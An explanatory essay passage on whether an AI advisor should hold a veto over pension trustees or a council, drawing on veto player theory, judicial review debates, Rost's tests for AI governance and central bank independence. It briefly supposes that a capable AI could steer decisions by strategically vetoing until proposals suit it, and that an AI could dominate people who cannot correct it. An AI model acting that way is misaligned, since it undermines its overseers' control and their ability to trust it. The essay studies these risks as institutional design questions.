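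Across all governments, the distance made no clear difference. It did matter in minimal winning cabinets, coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left. In these, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year to 14 as the distance rose from its smallest to its largest. Other cabinets could either lose a party and keep their majority or needed opposition votes, so the list of governing parties was a poor guide to who could block a reform. Tsebelis's own data on labour laws had shown the same pattern, which makes it less likely to be due to chance.

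A veto written into a charter slows a group down only if the group cannot, in practice, act without the holder's consent. An AI veto over "acquisitions" will not slow the trustees much if they can relabel a purchase as a loan. A veto is also only one of several influences on a group's decisions. Angelova and colleagues found that governments made about a quarter more reforms in years when the economy shrank.

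Unlike an AI advisor, coalition parties choose their partners and can leave. Crosson's *Stalemate in the States* (2019) offers a closer parallel. It examines American state legislatures where the rules let majority-party leaders keep bills off the voting calendar. Such rules add a veto player, as a charter would if it gave an AI advisor a veto. This usually widens the gridlock interval, and Crosson found that policy changed less as a result. Neither study can show whether the blocked changes were good ones.

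### The veto as an error filter

In the example of the line, the trustees and the AI disagree because they want different things. But people usually suggest an AI veto to catch mistakes, which calls for a different model. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) describes an organisation in which fallible people screen projects that are either good or bad. Requiring a second approval lets fewer bad projects through, but it also rejects more good ones.

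Suppose that 1,000 proposals reach the pension board over many years and that 700 are good. The board passes 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. The AI would pass 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. We assume for now that its errors are independent of the board's.

The board on its own approves 560 good proposals and 90 bad ones. The AI then blocks 56 of the good proposals (10%) and 72 of the bad ones (80%), so the fund ends up with 504 good proposals and 18 bad ones.

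Whether this is worth it depends on the stakes. If an average good proposal earns the fund *G* and an average bad one costs it *L*, the veto pays when 72*L* is greater than 56*G*. This means that *L* must be more than 56/72, or about 0.78, of *G*. The general formula for this break-even ratio is:

(share good × board's pass rate for good × AI's block rate for good) ÷ (share bad × board's pass rate for bad × AI's block rate for bad)

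The value of a veto depends heavily on how many of the proposals are good. If 900 of the 1,000 were good, the same AI would stop 24 bad proposals and 72 good ones, so the veto would break even only if a bad proposal did three times as much harm as a good one did good. An AI veto is therefore more useful to a board that receives many bad proposals than to one whose staff have already screened them out.

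Sah and Stiglitz also consider the opposite arrangement, in which a project goes ahead if either screener approves it. Here are the results for the pension fund:

| Whose approval a proposal needs | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board's | 560 | 90 | 470 |
| The AI's | 630 | 60 | 570 |
| Both (an AI veto) | 504 | 18 | 486 |
| Either one's | 686 | 132 | 554 |

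If a bad proposal costs as much as a good one earns, the veto is only slightly better than the board alone and clearly worse than the other two arrangements. It becomes the best of the four when a bad proposal costs more than three times what a good one earns. That might be true of a property venture that could ruin the fund, but probably not of routine purchases. The AI in this example is better than the board at judging both good and bad proposals, so at equal stakes a fund that cared only about results would let it decide alone. Advocates of a veto therefore need some other reason to keep the board in charge, such as its right to decide.

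Sah and Stiglitz also assume that screeners can tell each other only whether they think a project is good or bad. An AI advisor can explain its objection and so prevent many honest mistakes without a veto. The figures of 72 and 56 therefore compare a veto with having no AI at all, and they exaggerate how much a veto would add to good advice.

### When the board and the AI make the same mistakes

The calculation above multiplies the board's error rates by the AI's. This is valid only if the AI is no more likely to miss a bad proposal when the board has missed it. But a dishonest prospectus could lead both to make the same mistake, especially if the trustees used the same model to prepare for the meeting.

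Suppose the AI still passes 60 of the 300 bad proposals, but 45 of them are among the 90 that the board passes. The veto now stops 45 bad proposals instead of 72. If it still blocks 56 good ones, the break-even ratio rises from 0.78 to 1.24, and at equal stakes the fund would be better off without the veto. If all 60 are among the board's 90, the veto stops only 30 bad proposals and the ratio rises to 1.87.

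Shared errors about good proposals have the opposite effect. If the AI objects mainly to good proposals that the board would have rejected anyway, the veto loses fewer than 56 of them. Shared errors are therefore a concern when both would pass the same bad proposals.

The AI's overall accuracy is the same in all these cases, so the fund can't use a developer's test results to tell them apart. It would have to try the AI on past proposals that its own trustees approved and see how many of the failures the AI would have caught.

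### How proposers adapt

In the first row of the table of property shares, the absolute veto leaves the share a full percentage point below what the chair wants, even though the AI never blocks anything. The chair wants to raise the share from 2% to 5%, but works out that the AI would object and proposes just under 4% instead. The proposal passes, and the minutes record that the AI approved it.

A chair who wanted a higher percentage would lose more from the veto. If the trustee who wants 9% controlled the agenda, they could get almost 8% without the AI veto, because the trustee who wants 5% prefers anything between 2% and 8% to the present 2%. With an absolute veto, the most any chair could get would still be just under 4%.

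Political scientists analyze vetoes by starting from the last move and working backwards. Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998), as summarized in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, treats American lawmaking this way. The legislator in the middle proposes a bill, a group large enough to sustain a filibuster decides whether to let it proceed, the president signs or vetoes it, and Congress can then try to override the veto. A proposer who knows what everyone wants won't propose a bill that will fail, so vetoes should happen only when someone has misjudged the others or wants a public fight.

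Some evidence suggests that real legislatures behave like this. In France, as control passed between left and right, parliamentary majorities copied the Constitutional Council's exact wording into their laws so that the Council would not strike them down. In the United States, a study of state budgets from 1987 to 2011, summarised by PoliSciData, compared what governors requested with what legislatures enacted. Legislatures accommodated the governor more in states where overriding a veto took a larger majority, and the governors with the most extreme positions did best where overrides were hardest. One would expect this pattern if legislators were anticipating vetoes, though states with strict override rules may also differ in other ways.

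A veto can do more good than its record shows, because staff may drop bad proposals that they expect it to block. Suppose the investment staff respond to the AI veto by dropping half of their bad proposals, so that the board sees 700 good ones and 150 bad ones. If the AI's errors are independent of the board's, the AI then stops only 36 bad proposals and still blocks 56 good ones, so its record looks worse than before. Yet only 9 bad proposals get through, compared with 90 without the veto. But the staff may also drop good proposals that they expect the AI to block, and these would not appear in the record either.

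Proposers can predict an AI's veto much more precisely than a president's. If the staff have access to the same model, they can privately test a draft as often as they like. They can use the objections to fix real problems, which is helpful, but they can also keep rewording a bad proposal until it passes, much as some of Google Ventures' investors adjusted the inputs to their software. If each new version of a bad proposal has an independent 20% chance of getting past the AI, a proposer with three attempts has a 49% chance of success. The AI's apparent accuracy would then depend on how many attempts the charter allows and who can test drafts beforehand.

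### Does an AI have fixed preferences?

Veto player theory assumes that each player has a stable ideal point and compares every proposal with the status quo, but both assumptions might be false for an AI system.

Suppose the operator instructs the AI to object to any proposal that would leave more than 4% of the fund in property. If the fund already has 8% in property, this works very differently from giving the AI an ideal point of 3%. An AI with that ideal point would allow a cut to 5%, because 5% is closer to 3% than 8% is. An AI that follows the instruction literally would block the same cut, and the trustees would have to go down to 4% or less to get any reduction at all. To avoid this, the charter should require the AI to compare each proposal with what happens if it fails.

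Human veto players also bargain. A president may sign a bill he dislikes in return for support on another. In the theory, the core already allows for any such deal that the players can enforce. An AI that judges each proposal separately cannot make these trades, so it may leave a group stuck where a human with the same views would have found a compromise.

An update can also move an AI's ideal point when no trustee has changed their mind, much as updates to Google Ventures' software changed some companies' scores. If the pension fund's AI had an absolute veto, an update that moved its ideal point from 3% to 1% would widen the gridlock interval from 3–5% to 1–5%. If four of the five trustees could override the veto, the interval would stay at 4–5% however far down the AI's ideal point moved. The operator could detect such a shift by running the same old proposals, each worded several ways,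 through every new version.

An AI whose preferences never changed would cause a different problem. In *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, Tsebelis imagines a legislature of seven in which three members move far to the right. If an amendment needs five votes, the constitution can change only slightly, and if it needs six, it cannot change at all. Suppose that the fund has 5% in property and that the trustees who wanted 5%, 7% and 9% are replaced by people who want 10%, 12% and 15%. A majority of the new board would vote to double the share. The AI, which still prefers 3%, blocks any increase, and the two remaining trustees will not help to override it. The share stays at 5% until one of those two leaves or somebody changes the AI, so the new majority has a strong reason to pressure the operator.

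## When may an unelected body block a majority?

Judges have blocked elected majorities for more than two centuries. In the United States and many other countries, a court can refuse to apply a law it finds unconstitutional. This power, known as judicial review, works much like a veto, because a court can stop a law but can't pass another in its place. Scholars have debated judicial review for so long that most arguments over an AI veto already have a counterpart in that debate.

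### The counter-majoritarian difficulty

When the US Supreme Court strikes down a law, unelected judges defeat the representatives of people alive today. In *The Least Dangerous Branch* (1962), the legal scholar Alexander Bickel called this central problem the counter-majoritarian difficulty. He knew that Congress reflects public opinion imperfectly, but did not think this removed the difficulty. Jeremy Waldron's *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (2006) quotes Bickel's description of judicial review as "a deviant institution in the American democracy". Bickel still defended the practice, provided that judges used it with restraint.

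An AI advisor's veto is harder to justify than a court's, because voters may have even less indirect control over who holds it. An elected president nominates U.S. Supreme Court justices and elected senators confirm them, while a city's purchasing department may choose its AI advisor by comparing suppliers.

The difficulty is more or less serious depending on whom the veto blocks. Waldron objects to judges overruling an elected legislature, but not to their holding officials to the law, because officials act under authority that somebody else gave them. Pension trustees are more like officials, since they look after other people's money under rules they mostly did not write. A veto over their investments therefore takes less away from democracy than a veto over the city council would. Company directors have even less claim to speak for a majority of equal citizens, because shareholders usually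 get votes in proportion to their shares.

### Why should they decide?

Waldron argues against strong judicial review, in which courts can refuse to apply a statute or change its effect. Weak review is closer to advice than to a veto, because courts can only declare that a law violates rights. For example, a British court can issue a "declaration of incompatibility", but the law stays in force unless the government or Parliament acts.

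His argument against strong review rests on four assumptions about a society:

1. Its democratic institutions work reasonably well, and all adults can vote for the legislature.
2. Its courts also work reasonably well, although nobody elects the judges to represent them.
3. Most citizens and officials are committed to individual and minority rights.
4. They disagree in good faith about what those rights are.

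Waldron argues that in such a society there is no good reason to think judges will find the right answer more often than legislators. Judges have to give reasons and look closely at particular cases, but they spend much of their effort on precedent and wording instead of the moral question. In the 1960s the British Parliament seriously debated abortion, homosexuality and the death penalty, and liberalised the law on all three. American courts, by contrast, struck down about 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935.

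If neither side is clearly more accurate, fairness has to settle the matter. Suppose a city council bans leafleting in the main square because of the litter. A campaigner who opposed the ban can ask why these councillors got to decide, and why the votes of those who agreed with her did not count for more. The council can reasonably answer that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing the councillors, and that majority rule gives each opinion the most weight it can have while all opinions count equally.

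Suppose a court strikes down the ban. A shopkeeper who supported it can ask the same two questions about the judges, and the answers are much weaker. Elected politicians may have appointed the judges, but voters cannot remove them. The judges also decide by majority vote, and this is hard to defend as fair to the judges themselves, because they represent nobody and have no personal claim to an equal say.

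If an AI blocked the ban, the shopkeeper would get an even worse answer. The operator could run nine copies of the model and follow the majority, but no copy has a claim to a vote. The majority verdict could still be more accurate than a single copy's. Condorcet's jury theorem, which Waldron mentions as a possible defence of voting among judges, shows that a majority is right more often than its average member if each member is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. However, copies of one model will often make the same mistake.

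### Do courts defy majorities for long?

One answer to Bickel is that the conflict is mostly temporary. In *Decision-Making in a Democracy* (1957), the political scientist Robert Dahl examined the 78 cases in which the Supreme Court had struck down federal laws over its 167 years. Opinion polls did not exist for most of that time, so he asked whether the Court had resisted "lawmaking majorities", meaning a president and the majorities voting in both houses of Congress.

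Dahl concluded that the Court's dominant views were "never for long out of line" with those of lawmaking majorities, because presidents usually appoint justices who share their views and vacancies come up regularly. A new justice had joined the Court every 22 months on average, so a president could expect to appoint two in a four-year term. About half of the Court's decisions against federal laws came more than four years after Congress had passed the laws, by which time the original majority might have gone.

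The main exception was the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's economic programme of the 1930s. It accounted for 12 of the 38 cases in which the Court struck down a law within four years of its passage. Roosevelt waited four years for his first vacancy on the Court, and Dahl put the odds against such a long wait at four to one. By the end of his second term, he had appointed five justices.

Vacancies have been less regular since Dahl wrote. Jimmy Carter served a full term without appointing a justice, and no seat became vacant between 1994 and 2005. Some political scientists no longer think Dahl's account fits the Court. The account is also an awkward defence of judicial review, because a court that soon adopts the majority's view gives minorities little lasting protection. Dahl himself thought it naive to expect the Court to champion minorities.

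An AI does not retire, so Dahl's reasoning applies only if somebody who answers to the majority regularly chooses the model. For example, the pension fund's charter could let each new board choose a model after two years in office. If the board could change the model whenever it liked, the AI would seldom conflict with the majority but would also offer little protection, because the mayor's three trustees could replace it the week before they voted on the property venture. If the AI changed only when its developer updated it, its views would follow those of a company that no voter chose.

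### Protecting the vote itself

In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), John Hart Ely argued that judges should mainly protect the democratic process. A majority's decision deserves respect because everyone had a fair chance to take part and may win next time. People in power have a motive to deny their opponents that chance, so they are poor judges of whether the process is fair. Ely concluded that courts should keep the political process open and protect minorities whom prejudice shuts out of it, while leaving most other choices to elected politicians.

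Waldron accepts part of this. His argument does not apply where a prejudiced majority ignores a minority's rights, because his third assumption then fails. But he points out that losing a vote is different from being oppressed. If pension trustees vote three to two to cut surviving spouses' pensions, the spouses lose money, while the two dissenting trustees lose only the vote. The case for outside protection is strongest when the people harmed are also the people outvoted, for example if surviving spouses hold one seat on the board and the other trustees keep outvoting them for their own benefit.

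Even then, a court helps only if its judges are less prejudiced than the majority. Waldron also worries that relying on courts may delay reform of the legislature. The Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, but in his view ending segregation ultimately required legislation such as the Civil Rights Act.

Ely's argument about fair procedure applies well to an AI. Software could check whether every trustee received the papers on time, whether someone with a stake in the property venture voted on it, or whether a new rule would abolish the pensioners' seat. The answers are usually in the records, and the trustees have an obvious motive to overlook them. If the AI blocks a vote because a trustee had a conflict of interest, the others can vote again without that person, so the veto does not decide whether the fund should invest.

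Protecting a minority from prejudice is harder, because an AI can learn the prejudice from its data. Some American courts have used a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. As Rost recounts, a 2016 investigation found substantial racial disparities in COMPAS's predictions. A veto based on such a program could harm the people Ely wanted to protect.

### Tying one's own hands

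Another defence of judicial review compares a constitution to the ropes that tied Ulysses to his mast. He knew that the Sirens' song would tempt him to steer onto the rocks, so he had his crew bind him and ignore his later orders. On this view, a people that expects to be tempted can bind itself in advance, and judges merely enforce the decision it made earlier.

Waldron replies that precommitment works only if people have agreed on what they are binding themselves to do. A bill of rights may protect free speech without specifying whether a city can ban leaflets. If people later disagree about this, judges who choose one reading are settling a new dispute. Precommitment can guard against panic or temptation, but it should not be used to stop people from changing their minds for good reasons.

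This defence might appeal to a pension board that expects pressure from the mayor. The trustees could write into the charter that no more than a tenth of the fund may go into one venture. But a clerk with a spreadsheet could enforce that limit without an AI. An AI is more useful for a rule that requires judgement, such as a ban on "imprudent" investments. The trustees may never have agreed on what "imprudent" means, though, in which case the AI chooses a meaning for them.

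Ulysses also bound only himself, while a charter binds future trustees. Supporters of the veto may say that new trustees accept it by not repealing it. Waldron rejects the same argument about constitutions, which usually take more than a simple majority to amend. If three of five trustees can adopt an investment policy but removing the AI's veto takes four, a failure to remove it doesn't show that most trustees want it.

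### Preferring the safer mistake

In *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review*, Richard Fallon (2008) grants Waldron, for the sake of argument, that courts are no better than legislatures at identifying rights. He defends judicial review anyway, because some mistakes are worse than others. In American federal criminal trials, all jurors must agree to convict. This rule lets more guilty people go free and may well increase the total number of mistakes, but it protects innocent people from prison. Fallon thinks the legislature and the courts should likewise each be able to block laws that threaten fundamental rights.

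Suppose a council passes 100 laws, 20 of which violate somebody's rights. A court reviews them all and judges 70% of each kind correctly, which is worse than the council's record of 80 harmless laws out of 100. The court blocks 14 of the 20 bad laws and 24 of the 80 harmless ones. There are now 30 mistakes instead of 20, but only 6 are violations. Review is worthwhile if a violation is more than 24/14, or about 1.7, times as bad as losing a harmless law.

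Fallon's argument relies on four premises, which he finds plausible but does not try to prove:

- Courts have a distinctive perspective, so they notice some violations that legislatures miss.
- A legislature is more likely to violate fundamental rights by acting than by failing to act.
- Some rights matter more than others, and more than the majority's general claim to govern itself.
- Judicial review can prevent more moral harm than it causes.

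Whether the second premise holds depends on the laws already in force. In *Dred Scott v. Sandford* (1857), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not ban slavery in the federal territories, so blocking a law protected a terrible status quo. Fallon also accepts that his argument fails when fundamental rights conflict. If a council bans protests outside hospitals to protect patients' privacy, a court that overprotects the protesters' speech will underprotect that privacy. He thinks courts should mostly leave such cases to the legislature.

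Fallon's reasoning seems to justify adding vetoes without limit. He replies that blocking good laws also does harm, and that another veto makes most sense when its holder can see something the others can't. Courts have this advantage partly because they usually hear a case after a law has affected someone, which may reveal facts that legislators did not foresee.

An AI that reviews a proposal before the vote lacks this advantage, and it often reads the same papers as the trustees. The operator could give it a distinctive perspective by supplying other evidence, such as the results of the fund's last 40 property investments. Fallon's second premise is also less likely to hold for a pension board than for a legislature, because leaving money where it is can harm pensioners as badly as moving it.

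Allan Hutchinson (2009) argues against both Waldron and Fallon that there may be no reliable way to tell whether a decision about rights is correct. If so, deciding who gets better results first requires deciding who should judge them. This is less of a problem for an AI that predicts whether ventures will lose money, because the fund's accounts will eventually show whether an approved venture did. But the accounts can't show whether the leafleting ban violated free speech, so somebody must decide whose answers count as correct before anyone can report the AI's accuracy on questions like that.

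### Does being right give anyone the right to decide?

Even a perfect record would not give an advisor the right to decide for others. Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know that a patient should stop smoking but has no right to confiscate the cigarettes. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reached a similar result in *State v. Loomis* (2016). It allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, with warnings about its limits, but not to let its score determine a sentence. Later research found that its predictions were no more accurate than those of untrained volunteers, but by Estlund's reasoning even excellent ones would not have entitled it to decide who went to prison.

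Joseph Raz's service conception of authority is more favourable to an AI. On this view, an authority is legitimate in the normative sense if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Pension trustees already have a duty to invest carefully. If they would do this better by accepting the AI's objections than by trusting their own judgement, the AI could have some authority over them on that subject. They would need to be able to assess its record, even if they could not understand its reasoning.

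The AI's vetoes are hard to assess because the trustees can't find out how a blocked venture would have done for their fund, although they may be able to follow its results under another investor. Advice produces better evidence because the trustees will sometimes invest against it. A board persuaded by Raz would therefore want a long period of advice before granting a veto.

Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere in a person's life. A slave whose master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could give one at any time. By this standard, an AI that has never blocked anything may still dominate the trustees if they can't challenge or remove it. An operator who can secretly rewrite the AI's instructions also has power over the trustees. But an unchecked board can dominate pensioners too, so a veto the pensioners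 could control might make them freer.

In a later book, Dahl criticised guardianship, the idea that an especially wise group should rule. Guardians would need extraordinary knowledge and virtue, and he thought no group had shown that it had enough of either. Rost points out that a superintelligent AI might have the knowledge. The case against guardianship would then have to rest on something other than human ignorance, such as Estlund's distinction between an expert and a boss.

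### Rost's six tests

Rost combines these theories into six tests for an AI that helps to govern, and rejects any proposal that fails even one. The corrigibility test requires that people can correct the institution or shut it down. The subsidiarity test requires that decisions stay at the lowest level that can make them effectively. Rost first applies each test to an existing institution, giving verdicts in words rather than numerical scores, and then imagines a superintelligent authority.

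| Test | Existing institution | Result | Superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | COMPAS in sentencing | Partly fails, because its developer kept its workings secret | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Largely passes | Fails for now, but technical progress might help |
| Corrigibility | Roman dictators and modern emergency powers | Works while limits hold, but emergency powers tend to expand | Unsolved, but technical progress might help |
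| Non-domination | European Commission | Has many formal checks but too little political opposition | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Weak, because the Commission can persist | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Financial regulation since 2008 | Better than before, but still short of power to enforce rules | Fails, but better design might help |

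Rost imagines an AI authority far more capable than any human institution across a wide range of government work. A constitution limits it to certain subjects, and people can override or dissolve it and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that the AI is at least trying to do its job. Even so, it has structural failures on four tests: legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience. These failures come from the gap in ability or from relying on a single system, so ordinary technical progress would not remove them.

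Rost thinks better institutions might fix two of these failures. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits on the AI's mandate, and several AIs could check each other so that the arrangement did not depend on a single one. Legitimacy and non-domination are harder to secure. Under John Rawls's idea of public reason, governments owe citizens justifications that reasonable people could accept. A 200-page court judgment meets this standard if a patient reader can follow it. But if no human could understand an AI's reasoning, publishing all of it would not help, and Rawls's theory does not explain what would count as a proper justification.

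Non-domination has a similar problem. The usual remedy for a dominating institution is to replace its officials or strengthen its overseers. But if the AI dominates people because it is far more capable than they are, these changes may not give them real control. Pettit's theory does not explain what control would mean in that situation.

If nobody can evaluate an AI's performance, several safeguards fail together, because its overseers can't make good use of its disclosures, its answers or their power to punish it. By contrast, a secretive central bank may still have to answer a parliament's questions, and politicians may still be able to replace its governor.

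Critics could reply that these results are circular, since Rost applies theories made for people who can understand their rulers to an AI defined as beyond understanding. Rost answers that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions. This shows that the tests don't fail every institution, but the AI's failure on legitimacy still follows largely from how Rost defines it. Rost accepts that if better tools could make the AI's reasoning understandable, this failure would no longer require new theory.

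### Would a narrow veto with an override pass?

An override alone would not be enough, because Rost's imagined authority already has one. People must also be able to tell when to use it. Suppose the pension fund's AI objects that the seller of the property venture has counted the same building twice. The trustees can check the accounts and override the AI if it is wrong. If the AI reports only a 71% chance that the venture will harm the fund, they may not know whether to override it.

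A veto limited to objections that people can check could therefore avoid Rost's two hardest failures. Rost worries that an AI forced to reason in ways humans understand would lose its advantage over them. It would lose some of that advantage, but not all, because finding a mistake is often much harder than confirming one. An AI might spot the duplicated building in 3,000 pages of records, and a trustee could then confirm it in ten minutes.

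The other two failures would still need attention. Rost describes three ways in which an AI's mandate might grow: people might give it more work because it does well, a crisis might push it past its limits, or the limits might be unclear. A narrow veto could grow too. Trustees pleased with the AI's work on property might let it veto bond purchases, then staff appointments. Resilience depends on what happens when the system breaks down. A server failure should not stop the board's work, but if proposals pass automatically during an outage, a dishonest trustee might want the server to fail. Many pension funds might also use the same model and make the same mistake at once.

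A veto also cannot impose a new policy, which makes it less dangerous than the authority Rost imagines. But a very capable AI could get much of what it wanted by vetoing proposals until people made one it liked. An override protects against this only if trustees can recognise that the AI is doing it.

### Letting the public write the principles

One response to voters who object that they had no say in an AI's values is to consult them. Gilad Abiri's *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) starts from Constitutional AI, a method in which Anthropic trains its models to follow a written list of principles. Publishing the list lets people see and debate the general rules, but they still can't easily see why a model made a particular decision. Abiri calls this the opacity deficit. Another problem is that a private company drafted the principles. This is part of what he calls the political community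 deficit, which is that an AI has no roots in the society whose members must live with its decisions.

Abiri proposes that citizens help draft an AI constitution through hearings, assemblies and online consultations. Developers of the most advanced models would have to train their models on it, or have strong incentives to do so. Public bodies called AI courts would then decide example cases to show how the principles apply. He presents this as a thought experiment that assumes AI will greatly change who holds power and Constitutional AI works as its developers intend.

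Public drafting would give Waldron's shopkeeper a much better answer, because she would have had a say in the principles, though not in how the AI applied them to leaflets. Waldron's objection to bills of rights still applies here, because broad principles leave many disputes open. The AI courts would settle some of these disputes, but she could then ask why the courts' members should decide. The pension fund could try public drafting on a smaller scale by letting its members help draft the charter. Members would still need a specific reason for each veto, because the published principles would not show why the AI had blocked a particular venture.

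Engel observes that human brains are at least as opaque as language models, but people have thousands of years of experience dealing with one another. He is also cautious about whether written principles will change a model's behaviour. In the trolley experiment, he and his colleagues instructed each model to apply a given moral theory. Gemini's answers changed considerably, Mistral's somewhat, and Llama's hardly at all. It was difficult to get Claude to accept that it could decide on utilitarian grounds, that is, by comparing the total harm of each choice. Training on principles might work better than instructions, and newer models may respond differently, but a council should still test whether its AI follows the principles citizens wrote.

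Engel also distinguishes input legitimacy, which comes from people's influence over who governs and how, from output legitimacy, which comes from good results. He and other colleagues compared the two in an experiment. Participants earned money by doing a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax to organisations on a list of ten. By default, chance determined which organisation received the money, but participants could pay for a system that took account of their votes. The more influence a system gave them, the more they were willing to pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax.

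The researchers concluded that participants mainly wanted influence as a way to get results they liked, although their wish for it had looked like support for input legitimacy. They based this on the finding that most participants correctly believed others would also choose organisations they found acceptable. People might similarly accept an AI veto while they approved of what it blocked. Such acceptance would make the veto legitimate only in the descriptive sense, and people might withdraw their support after the first veto they disliked.

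German constitutional law, as Engel describes it, sets a stricter standard. The state may interfere with a person's freedom or property only under a statute, and the officials who exercise its power must owe their positions to a chain of appointments that leads back to parliament. Private bodies can sometimes exercise public power, but only with a specific justification, such as greater expertise. By analogy, a council could grant an AI a veto by law and appoint a named official to answer for it. This would strengthen the veto's legal basis even if the public disliked the system. Engel concludes only that AI can make government more or less legitimate, depending on how governments use it.

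### Where the two sides could agree

Waldron and Fallon could both accept some AI vetoes. Suppose the council, by an ordinary majority, passes a law that lets an AI block pension investments when the seller's accounts contain an error that the trustees can check for themselves. The council can repeal the law the same way, and the trustees were never meant to have unlimited power over the money, so Waldron's objection has little force. Fallon's reasoning supports the veto if losing a good investment is less harmful than making a fraudulent one, and if the AI notices errors that the trustees miss. The veto meets Raz's condition if the AI's record shows this, and Pettit's if the people it affects can challenge it and the operator can't secretly change it.

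They could also agree on a veto that protects fair procedure, such as one that stops councillors from cancelling the next election. Waldron's argument assumes a working democracy, and he allows that outside protection may be justified without one. Both would still need evidence that the AI and its operator were more trustworthy than the councillors.

Waldron and Fallon disagree about whether a second body should be able to block a council's ban on leafleting in a public square. If the council is working well and its members sincerely disagree about free speech, Waldron would let the majority decide, even though it may be wrong. Fallon would allow a second body to block the ban, because he thinks losing a freedom is worse than having litter in the square. Waldron would reply that a shopkeeper who supports the ban also loses something important if it is blocked, namely her equal say in what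 that freedom should include. Fallon admits that if governing together were a right as important as free speech, there would be no good reason to err on the side of speech. A more accurate AI could not resolve this disagreement, because it is about how much self-government is worth.

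## What does central bank independence teach about delegating a power to say no?

Central bankers, like judges, are unelected, but politicians usually chose to make them independent and could reverse that by changing the law. In May 1997, for example, a new British government announced within days of its election that the Bank of England, rather than ministers, would set interest rates. Governments do this because they know they will be tempted to lower rates before an election, when doing so can make voters feel better off and the inflation it causes tends to arrive after the vote.

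A central bank has more than a veto, since it sets the interest rate. But much of its value comes from its ability to refuse a government that wants low rates. If politicians are sometimes wise to give an unelected body that much power, a pension board might be wise to let an AI block some of its decisions. The argument for central bank independence is quite specific, though, and it supports fewer AI vetoes than one might expect.

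### Why a government might tie its own hands

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government's best plan may stop being the best once people have relied on it. The committee that awarded them the 2004 Nobel Prize explained that this problem, called time consistency, affects many decisions, including those on taxes and interest rates. Robert Barro and David Gordon then worked out its effect on inflation. In *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (1981), they describe discretion as a policy that gives no guarantees about the government's future actions.

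A short model shows why guarantees matter. Suppose a government wants zero inflation but also wants the economy to produce *k* percent more than its normal output. It tries to minimise this loss:

½π² + ½λ(*y* − *k*)²

Here π is inflation, *y* is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, and λ is the weight the government puts on output relative to inflation. Workers and firms agree on wages based on the inflation they expect, so output rises above normal only when inflation is higher than expected. In the simplest version, *y* equals inflation minus expected inflation.

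Let λ be 0.5 and *k* be 4. If people expect zero inflation, the government does best by creating 1.33%, because the surprise raises output and cuts its loss from 4 to 2.67. Once people learn to expect 1.33%, the government's best choice rises to 1.78%, and once they expect that, it rises to 1.93%. The process stops at 2%, where a further surprise would no longer be worth the extra inflation.

In general, for a given expected inflation rate πᵉ, the loss is lowest when π + λ(π − πᵉ − *k*) = 0. If people predict correctly, πᵉ equals π, so the inflation bias is π = λ*k*.

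At 2% inflation, output is back to normal and the government's loss is 6. If it could have convinced everyone that it would keep inflation at zero, its loss would have been 4. It has two points of inflation and no extra output, although it was neither foolish nor corrupt and everyone predicted its behaviour correctly.

The government already knew all this, so advice would not have helped. It needed a way to make its promise believable. A good reputation can partly do this. Barro and Gordon's *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983) shows that a government that deals with the same public repeatedly may hold inflation below the level in the simple model, though not down to the ideal. Reputation works less well on a government that cares little about the future, such as one about to leave office.

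A pension fund can have a similar problem. Suppose the trustees announce that they will never put more money into a local factory that the fund partly owns. If the factory later faces closure, they may prefer saving 400 jobs to keeping their promise. The factory's managers can foresee this, so they take bigger risks. If the managers believed an AI would block any rescue, they would be more careful, and the AI might never have to block one.

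### The conservative banker

Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. In the model, a banker with a λ of 0.25 produces inflation of 0.25 × 4, or 1%, which is half the government's rate. A banker who cared only about inflation would eliminate the bias.

The drawback appears when something goes wrong. Suppose a sudden rise in oil prices would cut output by 6% if the central bank did nothing. Inflation can soften the blow, but a conservative banker allows less of it:

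| Banker's weight on output (λ) | Inflation in a normal year | Inflation after the shock | Output after the shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the same as the government's | 2% | 4% | 4% below normal |
| 0.25 | 1% | 2.2% | 4.8% below normal |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 6% below normal |

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, concludes that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite extra weight on inflation. That weight should be smaller when shocks to the economy are larger. With the numbers used here, the best λ for the banker is about 0.08 if the standard deviation of shocks is 2% of output, and 0.25 if it is 5.6%, where a higher λ means relatively less weight on inflation.

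Lars Svensson proposed lowering the banker's inflation target instead of appointing a banker more averse to inflation. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (1995) shows that this can remove the inflation bias without making output less stable, provided that unemployment in one year does not carry over into the next. In the model, a banker with the government's own λ of 0.5 and a target of minus 2% would produce zero inflation on average and respond to an oil shock just as the government would.

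For an AI veto, Svensson's approach looks better than Rogoff's. Following Rogoff, an operator could make the pension fund's AI more cautious about everything, but it would also block sensible purchases after a market crash. Following Svensson, the operator would give it an exact limit on one kind of risk, which would do less harm.

### An override with a price

Susanne Lohmann kept Rogoff's conservative banker but let the government remove the banker if it accepted a known loss. *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) shows that the threat of removal makes the banker give way in extreme circumstances but leaves the promise of low inflation believable the rest of the time.

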